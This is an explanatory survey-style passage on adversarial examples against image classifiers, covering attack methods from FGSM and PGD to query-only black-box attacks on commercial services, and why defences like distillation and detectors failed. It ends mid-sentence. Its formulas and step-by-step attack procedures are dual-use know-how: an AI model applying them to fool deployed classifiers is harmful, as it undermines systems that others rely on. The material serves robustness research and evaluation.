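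For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues obtained bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Multiplying them gives

$$2.75 \times 10 \times 7 \times 7.5 \times 11 \times 3.12 \times 4 \times 4 = 792{,}792.$$

A typical layer can magnify a change in its input by a factor of up to about 5.5, and no single layer's factor is extreme. Because these factors multiply, the network's eight layers together can magnify a change by up to almost 800,000 times.

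A bound this large offers practically no protection. Suppose the network's score for the correct label is 10 points higher than its score for "ostrich". An attacker could close the gap by lowering the first score by 5 and raising the second by 5, which moves the output by $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$. The bound rules out only perturbations shorter than $7.1/792{,}792$, or about 0.000009. The perturbations that made the network label images "ostrich" were more than 200,000 times longer.

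This does not prove that the network is unstable, however, because each bound describes only the direction that a layer stretches most, and one layer's worst direction need not line up with the next layer's. For example, one layer might stretch horizontal distances tenfold and shrink vertical ones to a tenth, and the next might do the opposite. Each has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, yet together they leave every distance unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, while small bounds would guarantee that none do. They suggested penalising large bounds during training.

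Shalizi was not persuaded that the analysis explained adversarial examples, because a Lipschitz constant is a property of the whole function, while adversarial examples depend on how the function behaves near particular images. The bound also covers inputs that look nothing like photographs and, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged, does not explain why the same perturbation fools different networks.

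### Rare pockets near every image

It is strange that a network can classify nearly every new photograph correctly and yet misclassify an almost identical version of each one. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in improbable "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever find. Test images would almost never fall into a pocket either, so accuracy would stay high. Yet pockets would lie close to virtually every test image, and an optimiser could find them.

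"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggested that adversarial examples lie close to almost every input but rarely occur by chance. It compared them to the rational numbers, the numbers that can be written as fractions. There is a rational number between any two points on the number line, however close, but a number picked at random from the line has zero probability of being rational.

Although the idea fits the contrast between optimised perturbations and random noise, the comparison with fractions cannot be literally true, because a network's scores are a continuous function of its input. If an altered image scores highest for "ostrich" by a clear margin, so does every image close enough to it, so each pocket has some volume, unlike a single fraction. An image that the network labels correctly by a clear margin also has a small zone around it with no adversarial examples, whereas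 there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number. The paper's abstract calls the networks "fairly discontinuous", but "very steep in some directions" would be more accurate.

Members of Shalizi's reading group discussed the same idea. One pointed out that test error is an average, so a classifier could be wrong on a dense set of inputs without affecting its score. Shalizi agreed, but added "good luck proving that there is a countable dense subset of adversarial dogs". He suggested a simpler explanation, that the network may be "doing exactly what it's designed to do". Training rewards it for being right on a finite set of images with big gaps around each one, and does not require smooth behaviour inside the gaps. Another member, David Choi, wondered whether any classifier in a space with so many dimensions would have boundaries close to most points, an idea that mathematicians later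 developed.

Transfer is a bigger problem for the pockets hypothesis. Pockets scattered at random would be in different places in different networks, but the experiment with the two halves of MNIST suggests that the pockets partly coincide. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur, and left that question to future research.

### Early reactions

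The findings reached a wider audience in May 2014 through a post on the technology site Slashdot, *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net* (2014). The post raised the questions of what would happen if a self-driving car mistook a pedestrian for a clear road, and whether the human brain has similar built-in errors. The word "every" in the title went beyond the evidence, since Szegedy and colleagues had studied only a handful of networks, though they had found adversarial examples for all of them.

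By the end of the year, people were often discussing the paper together with a newer one by Anh Nguyen and colleagues, who had generated images that looked like static or abstract patterns but that networks labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. In KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow distinguished the newer images by calling them "rubbish class examples", because they do not belong to any class. Shalizi thought both papers showed that networks and people treat very different sets of images as alike, since changes that people cannot see can greatly affect a network's output, and changes that look huge to people can leave it the same.

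Zachary Lipton, then a PhD student in San Diego, thought the press had sensationalised both papers. In *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, published by KDnuggets, he argued that nearly all machine-learning methods are open to such attacks. For example, an attacker could fool a linear model that uses thousands of features by setting one feature to an extreme value and leaving the rest unchanged. The 2013 paper's results for linear classifiers support his argument.

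Lipton also argued that an attacker would need access to the model, which a spammer facing Google's filter is unlikely to get. The transfer results had already weakened that argument, as had Lowd and Meek's work on probing spam filters with test messages, but the transfer results did not refute it. At the smallest distortions, perturbations made for network A fooled network C on only about one digit in seventeen, so an attacker who could not see inside the target still had to accept a low success rate or change the image more.

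## How did attacks become faster and stronger?

The L-BFGS search from the 2013 paper was slow. In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single calculation. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reported how long both attacks took on a laptop. The search took more than 2 seconds per digit against a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds per picture against a CIFAR-10 network, while the single calculation took 10 and 180 milliseconds, respectively.

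### One step

Their fast gradient sign method relies on the fact that a small perturbation raises the loss by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where the $g_i$ make up the input gradient. The attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible without changing any value by more than $\epsilon$. No term in the sum affects any other, so the attacker can treat each value separately. The most that value $i$ can contribute is $\epsilon |g_i|$, which happens when the attacker moves it by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $g_i$. The best perturbation is therefore

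$$\delta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big),$$

where $\nabla_x L$ is the list of all the $g_i$ and the sign function turns each one into $+1$, $-1$ or $0$.

Suppose an image has only three pixel values, the gradient of the loss is $(2, -5, 1)$, and each value can change by at most $\epsilon = 0.01$. The attacker raises the first and third values by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.01, which increases the approximate loss by $0.01 \times (2 + 5 + 1) = 0.08$. Scaling the gradient down to fit the limit would instead give changes of 0.004, −0.01 and 0.002. The loss would then rise by only 0.06, because the first and third values would change by less than half of the allowed amount.

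On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, this one step made a softmax model (a linear classifier that converts its ten totals into probabilities) misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the fast gradient sign step is the most damaging perturbation the size limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a model that told 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the step only approximates the most damaging perturbation.

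### Several small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how much the approximation weakens the attack. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet network, on all 50,000 validation images. One step roughly halved the network's accuracy at the smallest perturbation sizes they tried, but raising the maximum change per pixel to 32/255 hardly lowered it further. A large step can move an image to a point where the gradient of the loss has a different direction, and the fast method does not recalculate the gradient there.

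Their remedy, the basic iterative method, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient before each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\big)\Big\}, \qquad x_0 = x.$$

If a pixel value moves more than $\epsilon$ from the original, the Clip function sets it back to that limit. It also keeps every value within the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues set the step size $\alpha$ to 1 on the 0-to-255 scale and took the smaller of $1.25\epsilon$ and $\epsilon + 4$ steps, so $\epsilon = 8$ meant ten steps. Biggio and colleagues had used a similar procedure in 2013.

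Taking many small steps fooled the network more often than taking one large step when each pixel could change by less than 48/255 of its full range. Above that limit, the small-step method stopped improving, while the one-step method eventually brought accuracy close to zero, but only by adding so much noise that people could not recognise the pictures either.

Raising the loss on the correct label often produces uninteresting mistakes on ImageNet, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also tried a targeted version, which lowers the loss on the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability. It made the network misclassify most images, even when each pixel could change by only a fairly small amount.

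### The nearest boundary

These attacks set a limit on how much the input can change and try to cause an error within that limit. DeepFool instead looks for the smallest change that causes any error. The L-BFGS search did the same for a chosen label, but DeepFool uses simple geometry to find the change.

Suppose a linear classifier computes $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and chooses between two labels by the sign of $f$. Its boundary is the flat surface where $f(x) = 0$. The shortest route from $x$ to this surface runs at right angles to it, and the change needed is

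$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

If $w = (3, 4)$ and $f(x) = 10$, then $r = -\tfrac{10}{25}(3, 4) = (-1.2, -1.6)$, which has length 2 and brings $f$ to exactly zero.

A deep network's boundaries are curved, so DeepFool approximates the network with a linear classifier around the current image, moves the image to that classifier's boundary, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two labels, it calculates the distance to the boundary with each other label and moves toward the nearest. At the end, it increases the whole perturbation by 2%, because it can otherwise stop on the boundary without crossing it.

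Against GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.19% of the image's length, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison favours DeepFool, because the fast method is designed for the L-infinity norm and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied it with a single perturbation size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. The comparison with L-BFGS is fairer, since both methods minimise L2 length. DeepFool's perturbations were slightly smaller on every network where both were tested, and DeepFool was at least 30 times faster.

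### The Carlini and Wagner attack

DeepFool accepts any wrong label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner returned to the harder problem of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label $t$. Their L2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the network's logit for label $i$, the raw score it computes before converting scores into probabilities. If the logit for "school bus" is 9, the logit for the target, "ostrich", is 4, and all others are lower, then $f = 5$. The search lowers $f$ by closing that gap. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ reaches zero when the two logits are equal and stays there if the "ostrich" logit rises further, so the search can then focus on shrinking the perturbation. A larger $\kappa$ makes the search continue until the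 "ostrich" logit is higher by $\kappa$, so the network makes the mistake with more confidence.

They chose this $f$ after comparing seven candidates. They found that the target's logit rises almost steadily along the line from an image to its adversarial version, while its probability stays close to zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. A search based directly on probabilities therefore has little slope to follow at the start. With random targets on MNIST, two candidates based on differences between probabilities succeeded less than half the time. They call cross-entropy, the usual loss in earlier attacks, the worst performer, but in their results it always succeeded, with perturbations about 25% longer than those from the logit gap.

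Two further choices made the search more reliable. Carlini and Wagner kept pixel values valid by writing each altered value as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$ and searching over $w_i$. This expression is always between 0 and 1, so the search never has to clip a value and cannot get stuck at the limit. They also looked for the smallest $c$ that still produced the target label, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each.

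The attack produced the target label on every image they tried, and its L2 perturbations were 2 to 10 times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks. They built two similar attacks, one that minimizes the L-infinity norm and one that minimizes the number of pixels changed. The second changed, on average, only 48 of the 89,401 pixels in an ImageNet picture to get some wrong label.

The table compares L-infinity attacks on Inception v3. Each cell gives the success rate and the average size of the successful perturbations, on a scale where one step in pixel value in an ordinary image file is about 0.004.

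| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100%, 0.004 | 2%, 0.064 | 0% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 100%, 0.004 | 99%, 0.01 | 98%, 0.03 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100%, 0.004 | 100%, 0.006 | 100%, 0.01 |

A one-step attack can cause an error but rarely a chosen one. Most of the improvement came from repeating the step, and Carlini and Wagner's method then reduced the size of the change. They wrote that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel could produce any desired label. Their averages support this when any wrong label would do, but a random target required changes of about one and a half intensity levels per pixel value, and the least likely label about two and a half.

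This precision takes a lot of computation. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, counted the predictions and gradient calculations needed to attack ResNet-50, an ImageNet network. DeepFool used about 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations per image, while the Carlini and Wagner attack used 16,000 of each. DeepFool also found slightly smaller perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in their tests, which ran the Carlini and Wagner code at its default settings. Carlini and Wagner had reported the opposite for ImageNet, with an average L2 distance of 0.32 for their attack and 0.91 for DeepFool. The ranking of two good attacks evidently depends on how carefully someone tunes them.

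### Projected gradient descent

Measuring robust accuracy does not require the smallest perturbation. It only requires knowing whether any perturbation within the budget works, and for this purpose Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent (PGD). Their version adds random starting points to the iterative method:

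1. Add a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to each pixel value.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than $\epsilon$ from the original or outside the valid range. (This is the projection.)
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Start again from other random points, and count the image as fooled if any run succeeds.

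On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, they used a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, with 20 steps in their hardest test.

Any search of this kind can stop at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at all nearby points but lower than at some point further away. To see how much this matters, they took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each image. The runs ended at many points far apart from one another, but the final losses for a given image were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, and called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks.

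If that is right, a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other gradient attacks. Their results mostly support this. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD, and its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step fast gradient sign method, 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD, and 46.8% against a version of PGD using Carlini and Wagner's loss. Testing with only the one-step attack would therefore have overestimated the network's robustness by at least 10 percentage points.

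Restarts still mattered on MNIST. A similarly trained network had 93.2% accuracy against one run of 40 steps and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps. A small difference in loss can determine whether a label changes, so attacks that reach similar losses may have different success rates. Ten images are also a small sample, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that there might be isolated maxima with much higher loss that gradient methods would rarely find.

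### One change for most images

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that would work on most images. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation $v$ of zero and goes through a collection of images one at a time. If adding $v$ to an image already changes its label, the algorithm moves on. If not, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would change the label, adds this to $v$, and shrinks the result to fit the size limit. It goes through the collection several times, until $v$ changes the labels of enough images.

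They built each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images, changing each pixel value by at most 10/255. When added to 50,000 images that the algorithm had not used, the perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on which of six networks was tested. Even a perturbation built from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. These rates include changed labels on images that the network had already got wrong, so they slightly overstate the number of new errors.

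The perturbations also transferred between networks, though less reliably. One computed for the VGG-19 network changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five, while one computed for GoogLeNet changed as few as 39%. An attacker could therefore prepare one pattern in advance and add it to any picture without further calculation or access to the target network.

### Attacking through a substitute

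An attacker who can query the target can usually do better, for example by training a substitute model on the target's answers. The hard part is choosing which inputs to send. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tried sending random noise, but a substitute trained on the answers learned nothing useful.

They had more success by starting with a few realistic images and using the substitute to generate the rest. The attacker gets the target's labels for the first images and trains a poor initial substitute on them. For each image, the attacker then uses the substitute's gradient to find the direction that changes the substitute's score for the assigned label fastest, and makes a new image a short way in that direction. These new images help locate the target's boundaries between labels. The attacker gets the target's labels for them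 and retrains the substitute on the enlarged collection, which doubles in size every round.

Papernot and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, had trained for them on MNIST. They started from 150 MNIST test digits, ran six rounds, and applied the fast gradient sign method to the substitute with a budget of 0.3. The MetaMind classifier misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. When they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, which grew to 6,400 images, the rate was 78.72%. That second substitute classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, so even a poor classifier can have boundaries similar enough to the target's for an attack to transfer.

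The same strategy, with simple logistic-regression substitutes, produced error rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. The researchers attacked models in their own accounts, so these results do not measure how well a company's finished product would have resisted the attack. The target does not have to be a neural network. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression could serve as substitutes for every type of model it studied except decision trees.

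### Attacking through queries alone

Transfer is less dependable when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can skip the substitute model and estimate the target's gradient directly. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) did this by raising one pixel value slightly, lowering it slightly, and comparing the two outputs to get the slope. The attack was as effective as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack in the paper's tests. But Inception v3 has 268,203 input values, so estimating the full gradient once would require 536,406 queries. ZOO saves queries by updating only a few values at a time, prioritizing the important ones.

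Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, tested changes to all the pixels at once. They drew $n$ patterns of random noise $u_1, \dots, u_n$, added and subtracted a small multiple $\sigma$ of each, and estimated the gradient as

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[P(x+\sigma u_j) - P(x-\sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j,$$

where $P$ is the probability the target gives to the label the attacker wants. Patterns that raise $P$ pull the estimate towards themselves, and patterns that lower it push the estimate away. The result is noisy, but it is good enough to use in PGD. With a budget of 0.05, the attack got Inception v3 to return a randomly chosen label for 99.2% of images, using a median of 11,550 queries. At the price they quoted for one commercial image service, that many queries would have cost about $22.

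Later attacks did not estimate gradients. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, drew a random direction from a fixed set and tried adding it to the image or subtracting it, a method that takes fewer than 20 lines of code. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, changed the colour of a randomly placed square and kept the change if it reduced the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label. The squares start large and shrink as the search goes on. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks, Square Attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries than the best previous L-infinity method. On some standard benchmarks it even succeeded more often than white-box attacks. An evaluator who runs only gradient attacks can therefore miss adversarial examples, though this does not contradict the conjecture about PGD, which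 concerned only attacks that use gradients.

Many services return a label without any probabilities, so an attacker has no slope to follow. The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, needs only the label. It starts from an image that the model labels differently from the original, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original. At each step it tries a small random sideways move and then a small move closer, keeping the new image only if its label still differs from the original's. On ResNet-50, its final perturbations were about as small as those of white-box attacks, but it took roughly 1.2 million queries per image. The changes became almost invisible well before that. A targeted label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on 90% of images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

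Since then, researchers have mostly tried to reduce the number of queries. Many label-only attacks compare two directions by finding the exact distance to the boundary in each, which takes a series of queries. *ADBA* (2024) instead tries both directions at the same distance. If only one changes the label, that direction is better, and the attacker does not have to locate either boundary precisely.

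Combining substitute models with queries can reduce the number of queries much further. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 substitute models against Google's commercial image-labelling service, with a budget of 12/255. The attack changed the service's top label on 91 of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries per image. However, any change to the top label counted as a success, even if the new label also described the picture correctly.

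## Why did most early defences fail?

Researchers began to propose defences within a year of the 2013 paper, but for several years almost every one failed once someone designed an attack specifically against it. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial MNIST digits back into the originals and put it in front of a classifier. It removed at least 90% of the errors, even when the adversarial digits came from a network whose examples it had not been trained on. However, the defence failed when they designed attacks that took the autoencoder into account.

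Gu and Rigazio then treated the autoencoder and the classifier as one longer network and searched for adversarial examples against the whole. For a classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, the average distortion needed fell from 0.084 without the autoencoder to 0.049 with it, so the defence made the system easier to fool. They suggested that the autoencoder had blind spots of its own because it had learned to clean up images independently of the classifier. They also saw that an attacker can backpropagate through anything a defender puts in front of a network.

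Gu and Rigazio's alternative, the Deep Contractive Network, penalises each layer during training for reacting strongly to small changes in its input. This raised the distortion needed to fool a network of the same design from 0.084 to 0.107, but the error on ordinary digits also rose, from 1.8% to 2.3%. The attack still fooled the network on every digit. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* noted that many stronger attacks had appeared since. However, Gu and Rigazio did attack the finished system, which many later papers that reported far better results did not do properly.

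### Defensive distillation

One of those papers was Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It adapted distillation, a method for training a small network to imitate a large one. The method changes the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which converts logits $Z_i$ into probabilities:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)/T}}.$$

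$T$ is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 10, 5 and 0 give probabilities of 99.3%, 0.7% and almost nothing at $T=1$, but 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6% at $T=10$.

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way, but at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record the probabilities it gives to every label.
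3. Train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, using those probabilities in place of the original labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

A badly written 7 might now be labelled "60% a 7, 40% a 1", so training no longer pushes the network to be certain about it. Papernot and colleagues expected this to produce a smoother network, whose output would change less when the input changed slightly.

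Their tests seemed to confirm it. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to make the network assign each image each of the nine wrong labels in turn, changing at most 112 input values per attempt. With distillation at a temperature of 100, the attack's success rate was 0.45% on MNIST, compared with 95.89% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 it was 5.11%, compared with 87.89%. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. Distillation also shrank the gradients. The average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with only 8 without distillation.

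In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner instead attributed those tiny gradients to large logits. Training at a temperature of 100 divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. They stay that large when the temperature is set back to 1. The absolute values of a network's ten logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it.

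Suppose the correct label's logit exceeds the runner-up's by 5 in an ordinary network and by 500 in a distilled one. The distilled network gives the runner-up a probability of about $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$, which is far too small for the 32-bit numbers these programs use. The computer rounds both the probability and its gradient to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities cannot move. But multiplying every logit by 100 does not change which one is largest, so this effect alone does not change any image's label.

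Carlini and Wagner's attack uses differences between logits, so the rounding did not affect it, and the attack produced the chosen label on every image. With random targets, distillation raised the average L2 perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They wrote that distillation had added "almost no value". That is slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where the perturbations nearly doubled, but a perturbation of 0.60 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values still changes each value by less than three steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

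Raising the temperature had made the older attack fail more often, but it did not change the size of the perturbations that the new attack needed. Even the L-BFGS search worked again once the attacker divided the logits by $T$. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the same change, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. An attacker could also ignore the distilled network's gradients, because adversarial examples that fooled an ordinary network with high enough confidence nearly always transferred to the distilled one.

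### A staircase has no slope

Researchers call this gradient masking because the defence hides the gradient that attacks rely on but leaves the adversarial examples in place. To illustrate, suppose a classifier takes a single input $x$ between 0 and 1, computes the score $s(x) = x$, and outputs "cat" when the score is below 0.6 and "dog" otherwise. An attacker starts at 0.57, a correctly labelled cat, and may change $x$ by up to 0.05. The slope of $s$ is positive, so the attacker increases $x$ until it crosses the boundary at 0.6.

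Now the defender rounds the score down to the nearest tenth:

$$\tilde{s}(x) = \frac{\lfloor 10x \rfloor}{10}.$$

The rounded score now changes in steps. It is flat at 0.57, so the gradient there is zero and a gradient attack stays where it started. A researcher who ran only that attack would count the input as robust. But the rounded score reaches 0.6 at the same place as the original score, so an input of 0.6 still fools the classifier.

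An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it by running the attack on the unrounded score and submitting the result. The attacker can also compare the rounded scores at two points further apart, such as 0.5 and 0.7, to see in which direction the score rises.

### Detectors

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from the first seven papers to propose any. They first assumed an attacker who does not know about the detector. Six of the ten methods were still much less effective than their designers believed, because the attack was stronger than those used in the original papers. One detector, a small network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against Carlini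 and Wagner's attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of the unaltered images.

They then attacked each detector with full knowledge of how it worked. For detectors that were themselves neural networks, they added "adversarial" to the classifier's ten labels as an eleventh, which scored highest whenever the detector flagged an image. An ordinary attack could then search for an image that this combined classifier would give the attacker's chosen label, and such an image would fool both the original classifier and the detector. Their tailored attacks evaded all ten detectors. By their count, five detectors gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

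Several detectors relied on side effects of particular attacks or datasets. One used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mix of standard patterns ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. The patterns that varied least contributed far more to adversarial MNIST digits than to real ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to faint marks that typical attacks leave on the borders of MNIST images, which are otherwise almost always blank. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank borders, the difference disappeared. Another detector flagged images whose internal representation looked improbable for their label, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial image looked more probable than the original 80% of the time.

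The most resistant method ran the network many times with random units switched off and flagged an image if the answers varied. The eleventh-label trick failed against this method, which still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner then searched for a perturbation that fooled many versions of the network at once, each with different random units switched off, and this succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had to be about five times as large, but people still could not see them.

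Combining weak defences did not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) attacked several combinations and found them not significantly stronger than their individual parts.

### Nine defences from one conference

By 2018, more researchers were testing their defences against strong attacks with many steps, and some defences appeared to survive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Because the study covered every eligible paper from a leading conference, its count is better evidence of how common the problem was than a collection of hand-picked failures would be.

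The table gives four of the results. The reported figures come from the defences' own papers.

| Defence | Method | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | Alters the picture, for example by rebuilding it from patches of clean images | Over 60% | 0% |
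| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Changes the picture's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Replaces the picture with a more probable one nearby | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns a pixel's value into a row of ones and zeros that changes only in jumps. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.68 both become 1111110000. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got past this defence by running it normally to compute the network's answer, but replacing the encoding with a smooth function when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps of the attack it still leads to an adversarial example. For a defence that cleans up an image and leaves it looking much the same, they computed the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing.

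Defences that rely on randomness require a different attack. A gradient calculated for one random resizing may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random resizings and looks for a perturbation that works on most of them. The paper that proposed the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over so many possibilities as computationally "impossible", but this method reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero.

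Masking can also weaken a defence that works. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, in which a network is trained on attacks against itself, had a reported accuracy of 80%. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. The attack used in training worked poorly against the staircase, so the network had learned to resist only weak perturbations. Adversarial training was also the basis of the two papers whose claims survived.

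The original results for thermometer encoding suggested that the white-box attack used to test it was too weak. A black-box attack, using adversarial examples made for another network, had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack had left it at 80%. A good white-box attack should never do worse than a black-box one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed other signs of this problem: a one-step attack works better than one with many steps, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.

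### When an adaptive attack is not adaptive enough

Both studies recommended testing every defence with an adaptive attack built for it, and researchers took the advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defence papers including such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

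Tramèr and colleagues then took thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although almost all had come with adaptive tests. They chose papers that illustrated different ideas, so the result does not estimate the failure rate for the whole field. However, they did not drop any defence that proved hard to break. Twelve of the thirteen teams agreed that the attacks on their defences worked, and the other team did not reply.

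The technical tools were already well known by then. The researchers who proposed the defences had often copied an "adaptive" attack designed for an earlier defence, or built a complicated one that was hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, guessed which part of the defence was stopping the attacks, and attacked that part as simply as they could.

One of the defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the loss jumps up and down and its slope at any one point doesn't show the wider trend. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined the defence with adversarial training. They had tried gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and attacks transferred from a separately trained copy, but had not tried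 any attack that queries the network directly. Tramèr and colleagues averaged across 20,000 random perturbations to find the general direction of the slope, took 100 steps, and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

Another defence checked whether an image's logits changed unusually when it added random noise. This works well against standard attacks because PGD keeps raising the loss and produces images that the network classifies with abnormally high confidence. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation stop right beside the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and made sure that the match held under noise. The network misclassified every such image and the detector caught none of them, though it did flag some unaltered images.

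When someone who understands a defence makes a serious attempt to break it, the result is much better evidence of whether the defence works than a long list of standard attacks that all fail for the same reason.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Few readers of a new paper have time to build an attack for it, and in the meantime nobody could tell good defences from bad ones. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put together a standard test called AutoAttack that runs without any tuning. It combines four attacks:

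- a version of PGD that uses the usual cross-entropy loss and sets its own step size;
- the same method with a different loss;
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation;
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients and so can get past some masking.

The automatic version of PGD starts with large steps. At set checkpoints, if too few recent steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size and goes back to the best image found so far. This removes a common source of error, since a badly chosen step size can make a weak network look robust.

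The other loss deals with the problem that defensive distillation had exposed. In its basic form it is

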